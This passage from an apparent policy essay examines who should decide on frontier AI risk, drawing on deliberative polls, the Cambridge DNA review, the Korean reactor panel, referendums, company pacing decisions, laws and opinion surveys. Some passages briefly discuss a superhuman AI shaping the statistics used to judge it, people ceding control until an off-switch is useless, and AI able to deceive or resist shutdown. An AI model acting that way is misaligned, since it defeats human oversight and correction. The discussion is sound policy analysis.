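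Estlund's argument relies on reasonable people being able to doubt who the experts are. A long public record would weaken the argument in that respect by making such doubt less reasonable. A society might therefore agree to let the panel make binding estimates, as long as citizens or their representatives set the limit. There is no comparable record for AI catastrophes.

### When nobody can follow the reasoning

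If superhuman AI arrives, the best forecaster may be the AI itself, and some people may want to give it power for that reason. It might have the technical knowledge that Dahl thought no human guardian could have. Rost assumes that the AI is at least trying to do its job, and asks whether it could rightly govern even a limited area, such as checking that countries obey a treaty. People could override it and would have to renew its powers regularly.

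Rost argues that three familiar tests of legitimacy all fail when an AI is far more capable than the people it governs, because each relies on people being able to judge what the AI is doing. Under the first test, rulers must justify their power with reasons that citizens can understand. Under the second, people aren't free if a ruler could interfere in their lives without effective control, even if that ruler is kind. Under the third, people may follow an authority they don't understand, as long as its record shows that its directives help them do what they already have good reason to do.

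Rost distinguishes reasoning that is hidden from reasoning that people could not follow even if they saw all of it. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit new crimes, but only with warnings about its limits. The company that made COMPAS kept its workings secret, though people could have understood them. Better tools for inspecting AI might reveal hidden reasoning, but they would not help if people could not understand it.

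A good record may not be enough to justify trusting a vastly more capable AI. People trust central banks without following every calculation, but legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace them. If the bank explains itself badly, legislators can still check inflation and replace its leaders. The AI's greater capability could make all three checks fail together. The AI might also influence the statistics that people use to judge it, and only the AI might understand whether those statistics still measured what people cared about.

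Rost expects a superhuman AI's reasoning to be incomprehensible but doesn't show that it must be. People can often check an answer they could not have found, as mathematicians do when they verify a difficult proof. An AI that had to present its decisions in a form people could check might pass some of these tests, though there is no comparable way to verify that a tax is fair. Rost also considers only a single AI, and accepts that several systems with different goals might restrain one another.

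People could give up control without deciding to. Lazar and Pascal expect that if AI governs better than people do, institutions will first let it carry out tasks, then let it choose which tasks matter, and eventually let it set their priorities. They note that human supervisors of automated systems often fail to step in when it matters. A legal right to switch the AI off would then be of little use, because the people who held that right would no longer know when to exercise it.

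## What happened when citizens decided on a dangerous technology?

In two well-documented cases, citizens who spent weeks or months studying a dangerous technology let it go ahead with conditions. Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, allowed genetic engineering in their city in 1977, and a random sample of South Koreans voted in 2017 to finish two nuclear reactors. Some national referendums have allowed a dangerous technology and others have rejected one, and in at least one of them many voters were also judging the government.

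### Scientists set the rules at Asilomar

By the early 1970s, biologists could join DNA from one organism to DNA from another, making what they called recombinant DNA. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments.

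In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to start again. Nearly all were molecular biologists, though the organisers also invited a few lawyers and some journalists. After less than four days, most of them agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them, and the riskiest would have to wait. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued similar guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines divided laboratories into four levels, from P1, the least secure, to P4.

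People who want scientists to regulate themselves often cite Asilomar, because the researchers stopped their own work before anyone was hurt. But the scientists who wanted to do the experiments also decided how safe the experiments had to be. They mostly discussed laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering people's genes. They were, if anything, too cautious about laboratory safety. The NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years, and ordinary recombinant DNA work has not caused the epidemics people feared.

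### Cambridge residents review the same research

Harvard University was planning a P3 laboratory when the mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, called a public hearing for 23 June 1976, the day the NIH released its guidelines. After a second hearing, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 laboratories, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. At the same meeting, it voted to set up a review board, whose members the city manager, James Sullivan, would choose. The council later extended the moratorium.

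Sullivan explained the choice of members in a letter from the City of Cambridge (1976). He rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a board of scientists. The city faced the issue because scientists disagreed about the hazards, and he thought it would be extremely hard to find scientists who had not already taken a side.

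He chose residents instead. The board that delivered the verdict had eight members, though early reports listed nine. They included a structural engineer, a nun who worked for a hospital's board of directors, and Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor who became chairman. None was a research scientist, but two had expertise relevant to part of the question, one as a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases and the other as a public health nurse. The board could hire scientific consultants and ask the universities for laboratory plans and safety reports.

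The Harvard Crimson's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents to Sit* reported a two-month deadline for the board, which took more than four months to finish. The Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. They unanimously recommended allowing the research under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

The council passed nearly all of the recommendations on 7 February 1977, by nine votes to none. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required all P3 experiments to use specially weakened bacteria and banned anything more dangerous. Universities had to train laboratory staff, try to detect experimental organisms in workers' bodies, and report unusual illnesses. A new city committee could inspect laboratories. Violators could be fined $200 a day,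 and the health commissioner could close their laboratories.

Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* that the board took most of these safeguards from other groups' studies, and that the rule on weakened bacteria came from a University of Michigan report. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought that rule was strict enough for even more dangerous experiments. But he praised the board's work, and so did George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research.

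According to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*, Mayor Vellucci voted for the rules only after failing to get a total ban, and filed an affidavit recording his strong opposition to them. One councillor said the city couldn't stop the research anyway, because scientists would do it "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town.

The two groups reached similar conclusions about the risk. The residents' main contribution was to add local inspection and a way to find out if something had gone wrong. It also mattered that the people deciding had no experiments of their own to protect. The good outcome is only weak evidence that they judged the danger well, because a board that added no safeguards would probably have had the same outcome. Wald's praise is better evidence about the process, since he disagreed with the result.

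The geneticist George Church, who did some of the early research, later told The Harvard Crimson that the fear had been overblown and underblown "at the same time". People had worried about accidental releases but ignored the possibility that someone would use the technique for bioterrorism. The scientists at Asilomar had not addressed that possibility either, so having residents decide instead did not correct the omission.

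### South Korea's unfinished reactors

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in 2017 after promising to cancel two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Builders had completed nearly 29% of the work, and the project had cost 1.6 trillion won (about $1.4 billion). Moon's government suspended construction, and he promised to follow the decision of a panel of citizens.

The method was a deliberative poll, in which a randomly selected group answers a survey, hears evidence, discusses it and answers again. James Fishkin, the political scientist who invented it, argued in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why deliberative polling?* that the choice about the reactors was partly about values, and asked whose values technocrats would use if they decided alone.

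A committee of nine ran the process. *A Study on the deliberative poll in decision making process* (Kim, Lee and Lim, 2018) reports that expert institutions nominated 29 candidates for the committee, and the two sides in the dispute struck out 12 of them. Energy specialists could not join.

To find the citizens, pollsters surveyed 20,006 adults across the country by telephone, balancing the sample by region, sex and age. *The Effects and Antecedents of Perceived Fairness in the Deliberative Process* (2021) gives the number willing to take part as 5,047, while Participedia, an online database of public participation, gives 5,981. By either count, at least 70% of those surveyed did not volunteer. The organisers selected 500 volunteers, matching them by sex, age and initial opinion of the reactors, and 471 completed the process. Matching by opinion stopped either side from dominating the panel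 by volunteering in greater numbers, but the volunteers may still have been more interested in politics than the people who declined. Each participant received 850,000 won, or about $750.

Participants had about a month to prepare. They received a 70-page book with a chapter by each side, and half the copies had the two chapters in reverse order. They could also watch 11 online lectures and send questions to experts. From 13 to 15 October they met in person, discussed the arguments in groups of nine or ten, and questioned speakers from both sides.

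Surveys at the start and end of those three days show how individual opinions moved.

| View on 13 October | Stop on 15 October | Resume on 15 October | Undecided on 15 October | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop building | 147 | 3 | 3 | 153 |
| Resume building | 8 | 198 | 3 | 209 |
| Undecided | 36 | 64 | 9 | 109 |
| Total | 191 | 265 | 15 | 471 |

The discussion mainly persuaded undecided people to take a side. Support for resuming grew because 64 of them chose it, while 36 chose to stop. Only 11 people switched sides, eight of them to oppose building. In the published percentages, which differ slightly from these counts, support rose from 44.7% to 57.2% for resuming and from 30.7% to 39.4% for stopping.

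These figures cover only the last three days. Participants had already had the book for two weeks, so some may have changed their minds earlier. That could explain why the analysis of the final weekend found no significant effect of age, even though the committee's chairman said that many people in their 20s and 30s had changed their views (Jung, 2017, *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*).

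In the final vote, 59.5% chose to resume building the reactors and 40.5% to stop. But 53.2% wanted South Korea to reduce its use of nuclear power, while 35.5% wanted to keep it at the same level and only 9.7% to expand it. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the ‘Public Opinion’ in South Korea*, concludes that participants cared most about safety and chose to finish the reactors as a practical step, because the country could not switch to other sources immediately. Japanese newspapers had reported the vote as a rejection of Moon's plan to phase out nuclear power.

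Moon accepted both parts of the result. World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision* reports that he agreed to resume construction and said the government would allow no other new reactors. The reactor company put the cost of the three-month pause at about 100 billion won.

The second part did not last. In January 2026 a later government decided to go ahead with two more reactors. It relied on two policy forums and ordinary opinion polls, in which over 60% supported the new projects, according to Financial News (2026). The Asia Business Daily described public acceptance as the most significant factor in the decision. Public opinion may have changed since 2017, but the government did not give a new panel the months of preparation that the first one had.

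### Three referendums

A referendum lets every adult citizen take part, but most voters won't spend a month preparing, and they may use the vote for other purposes.

| Vote | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, November 1978 | Start the finished nuclear plant at Zwentendorf | 49.5% yes, 50.5% no |
| Sweden, March 1980 | Choose one of three plans to phase out nuclear power | 18.9%, 39.1% and 38.7% |
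| Switzerland, June 1998 | Ban genetically modified animals, the release of modified organisms and some patents | 33% yes, 67% no |

Fewer than 30,000 votes decided the Austrian referendum. The chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, wanted to open the completed nuclear plant and had hinted at resigning if he lost. This gave conservatives who favoured nuclear power a reason to vote no. If as few as 15,000 supporters of the plant voted no to get rid of Kreisky, they changed the result. He stayed in office and won a larger majority the next year. Parliament banned nuclear power, and the plant never opened.

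Sweden's vote followed the accident at Three Mile Island. All three plans on the ballot included an eventual phase-out, so voters who wanted to keep nuclear power indefinitely had no plan to support. The first two had almost the same policy on reactors, allowing 12 to operate until the country could do without them. They were separate plans because the Social Democrats did not want to share one with the conservatives, and added public ownership to theirs. Under the third plan, the six reactors then running would have closed within ten years. The first two plans together won 58% of the vote, but no single plan won a majority. Parliament set 2010 as the date for the last closure but later dropped it, and Sweden still has six reactors.

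The Swiss proposal came from campaigners who had collected enough signatures to force a vote. The government and the parties of the centre and right opposed it, while the Social Democrats and Greens supported it. Drug companies spent heavily on the campaign, and scientists marched to defend medical research. In 2005, however, 56% of Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops. The two results are compatible if voters wanted genetic engineering in medicine but not in farming. Similarly, Americans in 2015 were much happier with modified plants for fuel than for food.

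Party conflict matters less in a deliberative poll, because participants study the evidence and no candidate wins or loses. It doesn't disappear, though. Korea's opposition parties demanded that Moon apologise for wasting money after the panel announced its decision.

### Britain's open meetings

In the summer of 2003 the British government held a national debate called *GM Nation?* on whether farmers should grow genetically modified crops. Anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a questionnaire. Organisers counted several hundred meetings, and about 37,000 people returned questionnaires. The great majority of answers were hostile, and more than half of respondents said they never wanted the crops grown in Britain.

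Critics objected that the meetings had mostly attracted people who already had strong views. The organisers had anticipated this, so they also recruited 77 people who were not involved in the issue to discuss it in small groups, with two weeks between sessions to learn more. These people were less certain than those who came to the open meetings. A separate national survey by the debate's evaluators also found that the wider public was more ambivalent than the open meetings had suggested, though still more opposed than in favour.

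As the small groups learned more, they saw some additional benefits but grew more concerned about the risks. In 2004 the government allowed one type of modified maize under strict conditions, which it could defend as a cautious response to the debate. Many participants thought the government had ignored them. The manufacturer soon abandoned the maize, saying the conditions made it uneconomic.

### What deliberation changes

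Kim and colleagues report that the Korean panel's average score on a knowledge test rose from 2.8 to 4.8 and then to 6.0 over three surveys. More than 90% of participants followed the online lectures, giving the subject far more attention than most voters give any policy.

*How deliberation changes public opinions on nuclear energy* (2020) found that learning through deliberation deepened political divides in the Korean panel. This could happen even though so few people switched sides, because undecided people could move towards whichever position suited their politics. Kahan and others similarly found that Americans with more scientific knowledge were more divided about nuclear power. Still, the Korean participants rated their discussions as fair and respectful, so they may have become more divided without becoming more hostile to one another.

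People who thought the Korean process was fair were more likely to change their opinions. *The Effects and Antecedents of Perceived Fairness in the Deliberative Process* treats fairness as the cause, but participants rated it only at the end, and some may have rated the process as fairer because they had just made up their minds. The study also had no comparison group of people who missed the discussions, so it can't show how many participants would have decided anyway under the pressure of a coming vote.

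Deliberation can also increase opposition to a technology. Matsui (2020) compared Korea's poll with one that Japan's government held in 2012, the year after the Fukushima accident, on how much nuclear power the country should use by 2030. In Japan, support for abolishing nuclear power rose significantly during the deliberation. The Japanese panel chose a long-term goal soon after a disaster, while the Koreans decided on two partly built reactors. When the Koreans considered the long term, most also wanted less nuclear power.

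People seem to agree more easily when they can attach conditions. A Cambridge resident who distrusted Harvard could accept the research because the city would inspect the laboratories, and a Korean who disliked nuclear power could support finishing two reactors and still recommend using less of it. Austrians voting on the Zwentendorf nuclear plant could only choose to open it or keep it closed.

### Who chooses the experts and the question

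Organisers can influence a panel without telling anyone how to vote. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, point out that participants in a deliberative poll choose from options set by someone else. The Korean panel considered a reactor project that was already under way, and could not decide whether to start it. Commentators also complained that Moon had pressured the panel by stopping work on the project before the panel met.

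Both sides watched the evidence closely. The Korean Nuclear Society (2017) complained that its side had made 19 objections to the opponents' chapter of the book, and that the final version corrected two points, added notes to five and left the other 12 unchanged. The committee had asked experts to check the numbers in the book but not the other arguments. The Shin-Kori 5 and 6 pro-construction delegation (2017) protested when the committee asked the government to stop state research institutes and the reactor company from helping its campaign. Both groups had a stake in the result, but their side won, so the decisions they complained about probably didn't determine it. Participants mostly complained about having too little time to talk.

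Kim and colleagues report that people who lived near the reactors could not join the panel, though some spoke in its debates. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) criticised the lack of attention to their views. The organisers wanted to keep out people with a direct stake, but the all-affected principle would favour including these residents, because they would suffer most from an accident. Even without the exclusion, a national random sample of 471 would have contained very few of them.

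Even a well-chosen panel reaches a conclusion that the rest of the population has not. Revel and Pénigaud describe this as what the public would think if it had a better chance to consider the issue. Citizens outside the panel did not consent to its decision. Nothing required the Korean government to follow it either, though Moon's advance promise gave the participants more influence than the law did.

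### Deliberation about AI

A superhuman AI panel would have no half-built reactor to inspect, and its experts' estimates of the chance of extinction would differ by a factor of ten or more. The exercises held so far have mostly avoided that problem because they were about other questions, and neither of the following two covered whether anyone should build superhuman AI. In 2023 Stanford University and Meta, which owns Facebook, ran a deliberative poll on chatbots with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and published the results in 2024. Participants again accepted a technology with conditions: they were generally willing to let chatbots use their past conversations if companies told them about it. In early 2024, 60 randomly selected people in Belgium met over three weekends to advise on European AI policy.

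One study did survey people about that danger before and after they heard an argument, but it took place at a book talk. In March 2026 about 180 people came to Harvard to hear Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, and then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments. The audience also asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports the answers of the 89 people who completed both surveys.

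The mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change because people chose from broad ranges and the median answer moved up by one range.

| Familiarity with the subject | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell |
|---|---|---|---|
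| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The people who knew least changed their answers most, and all of those who changed moved toward the speaker's view. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, which is too few to show a trend. The share of people who felt very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. But nobody tested what they had learned, and an hour of discussion can make people surer of an estimate without making it more accurate.

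This audience wasn't representative of the public. People had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, much as campaigners had chosen to attend Britain's open meetings, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The question also included the assumption that AI companies would face little outside interference. Kestin challenged Soares, but no second speaker argued that the danger was small or that delay would lead to deaths.

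The results are more useful as a warning to anyone planning a citizens' assembly on superhuman AI. Most of its members would know little about the subject, and such people were the easiest to persuade in this audience. The choice of speakers could therefore matter more than it did in Korea, where people had argued about nuclear power for years. Organisers could test the speakers' influence by randomly dividing the citizens into several groups and giving each a different panel of experts. If the groups reached similar conclusions, their recommendations would be harder to dismiss as the work of whoever chose the speakers.

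## Who decides on frontier AI today, and who do people want to decide?

As of December 2026, each AI company decides whether to train a more capable model and whether to release it, under a safety policy it wrote itself. Laws in the United States and Europe mostly require companies to assess risks and report problems. In polls, most Americans want slower and more closely regulated development, but they disagree about who should control it, and very few rank AI among the issues they care about most.

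### What the companies decide

On 30 November, Anthropic's head, Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He had already called for slower AI development in September, as Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from making models more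 capable to working on safety.

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If every American company had waited as long, they would have given up 12% to 23% of that lead, but the others didn't wait. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an AI Futures Project estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

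Anthropic made this decision alone, and nobody outside the company could have prevented it from going ahead. Amodei also wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop", but the company would still be the judge of that. Outsiders have a growing role in estimating the risk. In October, Anthropic gave six staff of the evaluation group METR access much like an employee's, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators*. The evaluators can't stop a training run, but they can publish a warning. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them.

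In his essay, Amodei argues that the danger from AI depends on how carefully people build and govern it, so the chance of disaster is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He is probably right, so a forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% has to guess who will be in charge and what they will do. Changing who decides could therefore change the risk as well as how much of it people accept.

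### What the law requires

The main American laws on frontier AI come from three states. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the first two laws in the table and gives the Illinois law's starting date. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the audits.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
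| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | In stages | Test the most capable models, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents |

None of the three state laws requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a model, and none limits how capable or dangerous the model may be. The company writes the framework and chooses the limits in it. California can fine a company that breaks its own framework, but the company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. Its law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so that fine would be less than 0.2% of any covered developer's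 annual revenue.

The EU comes closest to giving a public body a veto. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a company that refuses. The Commission could therefore keep a superhuman model off the European market if it found the risk too great. But the Act doesn't apply to research and development before a model goes on the market, and gives the Commission no power over a company that trains a model in Texas and uses it only there. None of the four laws lets a public body forbid anyone from building superhuman AI.

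Some of the danger from a frontier model could come before its release. A thief could steal the weights of a finished model, or the company could use the model to speed up its own research. A regulator who first examines a model when it goes on sale would be too late to prevent either.

President Trump met AI leaders in late September, but *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported at the end of October that no federal AI law had passed. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage.

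### Proposals from companies and governments

Amodei wants legislation as well as voluntary restraint. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. The first three would give outsiders more information. The last two would go further by restricting how fast companies could advance. Amodei has also worried that governments will act too late, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compared them to Treebeard, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

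On the day Anthropic announced its delay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would rise over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

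They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* words,

perplexity = exp[ −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p* ]

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. If it gave the right word 1 in 4, its perplexity would be 4, so lower is better. (In practice, models predict pieces of words.)

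Perplexity is easy to measure and changes smoothly, so a company could tell when it was approaching a limit. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate but replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected it to push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error at tasks. This can make a model much better at hacking, for example, without making it much better at predicting ordinary text.

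Even with a perfect measure of ability, someone would have to decide how much risk to allow at each level and whether a company's safeguards were adequate. If the companies made these decisions by agreement, they would be judging one another, which is better than each judging only itself. But they all share an interest in continuing, and the public would have no vote.

On the same day, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter (2026). A principle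 that humans must keep control is easy to sign, since Altman and Amodei say they want the same thing, but it is difficult to choose who declares that a particular system would break it.

In early September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that goes much further. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, it would halt "advanced" AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI that can surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut it down. If a system must do both to count, a developer could argue that its superhuman model was legal because it had always shut down when told to. The regulator would then have to judge whether the model would keep doing so.

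Supporters of the bill often cite the companies' own staff. Evan Hubinger, who leads some of Anthropic's alignment research, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at above 10%, though he thought the risk from present models was low. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan, said "even a 5% chance" of a disaster such as a released bioweapon would be too great. Unlike Hubinger's estimate, Lawrence's statement is a judgment about how much risk to accept, which voters elect people to make.

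### A ban with two conditions

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". Experts and the public would each have a veto, which neither has under present law. But the statement doesn't define either condition or say who would decide whether it had been met.

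To measure scientific consensus, someone would have to choose the scientists and define "safe". Safety researchers are far more worried than most other people who publish on AI, so a panel of them could take years longer to agree that superhuman AI is safe. In the large surveys of AI authors, about 60% of respondents put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or less, and about half put it at 5% or less. If "safe" meant a risk of at most 10%, a majority would already agree, though 60% is hardly a broad consensus. Almost nobody would agree if it meant meeting the limits that British regulators apply to nuclear plants. If scientists gave only probabilities, as Jeffrey advised, someone else would have to choose the limit.

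Public buy-in may sound simpler, because pollsters measure opinion all the time. The Future of Life Institute had just published a poll, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which reports that 64% of 2,000 American adults thought superhuman AI should never be developed or should wait until it was proven safe and controllable. Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran the survey, gives a breakdown in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025).

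| View of superhuman AI | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only once proven safe and controllable | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business, or as fast as possible | 16% |

If scientists reached a consensus that superhuman AI was safe, everyone in the second row believed them and nobody else changed their mind, support would rise from 16% to 50%. Winning over everyone in the ambiguous group as well would bring it to 66%. Whether that counts as strong buy-in depends on whether the rule requires a bare majority, two thirds or three quarters. The poll covered only Americans.

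### Does knowing more make people more worried?

Bryson Gillette also tested what people knew about AI by asking whether it could already do certain tasks. The researchers grouped people by how many of 16 answers they got right.

| Score | Share of people | Never build superhuman AI, or wait for proof | Extinction is a good reason not to build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (12–16) | 24% | 72% | 79% |
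| Moderate (8–11) | 61% | 64% | 65% |
| Low (0–7) | 15% | 49% | 48% |

People with high scores were clearly more cautious, but the test may explain part of the pattern. Two of its correct answers were that AI can already deceive people and that it can already act to avoid being shut down, and most people got these wrong. Anyone who believes both is likely to worry more about AI and also gets a higher score. Some low scorers may have clicked through the survey without reading it, which would pull their answers towards the middle.

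People who described themselves as experts were less cautious. Among AI and machine-learning workers, 52% supported unrestricted development, the highest figure for any group the report lists. Yet heavy regulation was the policy they supported most. Since more than half supported each policy, some must have supported both. Respondents rated each policy separately, and many people will agree to several attractive-sounding policies that can't all happen.

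The headline results overlap in the same way. The poll found 73% support for slow, heavily regulated development and 64% for an immediate pause until AI is proven safe, so at least 37% of respondents must have supported both, although development can't be slow and paused at once. Some may have meant they would accept either. A lawmaker who wants to know which they prefer would have to ask them to choose.

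### How the wording changes the answer

Polls differ on how many Americans think AI is moving too fast. In May 2026, 71% told The Economist and YouGov that it was, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In late September, 64% agreed in a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. That included 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% of adults thought AI was moving too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). But another September poll, of 1,502 registered voters, found that only about half thought AI was moving too fast. It was conducted for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). The polls used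 different samples and probably different wording, so these results don't show that worry was falling.

Answers vary more when people consider what to do about AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found less support for strict regulation. The table compares these results with the institute's survey, the September 2026 Bryson Gillette poll that Mousicos reports, and a poll on the Sanders and Casar bill by the progressive polling firm Data for Progress.

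| Pollster or sponsor | What people considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News | A careful approach, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 to 2 in 10 |
| Future of Life Institute | Slow, heavily regulated development | 73% support |
| Data for Progress | A pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Rutgers University | Strict regulation because of AI's risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% to 25% |
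| Bryson Gillette | Companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything | 58% oppose |

Fox News and Rutgers both asked people to choose between caution and progress. Fox News asked about being "careful", which almost anyone can favour, while Rutgers asked about "strict regulation", a policy with opponents. Rutgers also found that 16% chose neither option. Excluding them raises support for strict regulation to 70%, still about 10 points below the Fox News figure.

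The 68% support for the bill seems to conflict with the institute's poll, in which only 30% wanted superhuman AI never to exist. Opposition may have grown during the year between the polls. But the bill combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so people who wanted only the pause may have supported it anyway. The different definitions probably mattered too. The institute asked about AI that exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The bill covers AI that can also resist being shut down, which someone could reasonably want to ban even if they welcomed the kind the institute asked about.

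Most of these sponsors have a position on AI, so their questions need a close reading, but that doesn't make their results false. The institute gave people a fairly balanced description of superhuman AI, which included both supporters' expectations of enormous benefits and critics' warnings of extreme risks. Polls by news organisations and universities also found opinion leaning the same way as polls by campaigners did. The direction of American opinion is clear, but the polls don't show whether the public wants a licensing system, a pause or a ban.

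### How much it matters to voters

AI came last of the 13 issues that people in the poll for Bores's group said they cared about. This result is more credible because the sponsor would have preferred a different one. Similarly, Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, found that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed in May and June thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

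A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction but didn't put it among their top two political issues. Another 2% or so expected extinction and did put it there. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else. The figures are rounded, so the exact gap is uncertain, but expecting extinction seems to have made people hardly any more likely to treat AI as a leading political issue.

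A person can worry about extinction and still put the cost of food first, because food is expensive now and a politician might do something about it. Ranking extinction lower doesn't necessarily mean that people don't care about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that there was nothing he could do to control AI. Others may say that extinction is "likely" without really believing it. People's estimates of the chance fell sharply when researchers asked for odds.

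A politician who ignores a 64% majority on the speed of AI development will lose few votes if those people choose candidates on other grounds. AI companies have strong reasons to lobby, so a large but only mildly interested majority can easily lose to them. AI may influence elections more through local issues such as data centres, an issue that helped Lawrence win his nomination.

### Who people want in charge

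The Future of Life Institute asked adults who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. They most often favoured international scientific organisations, with national regulators very close behind, followed by independent scientific organisations and the companies developing AI. About half favoured either international or independent scientific organisations. Adults who scored low on the knowledge test most often favoured the companies.

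The question grouped together all the decisions that experts and citizens might split between them. Some people may have chosen a scientific body because they trust scientists to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, without wanting it to decide how large a chance is worth taking. People may also have chosen scientists partly because they dislike the alternatives. No international scientific organisation has the legal power to stop a company.

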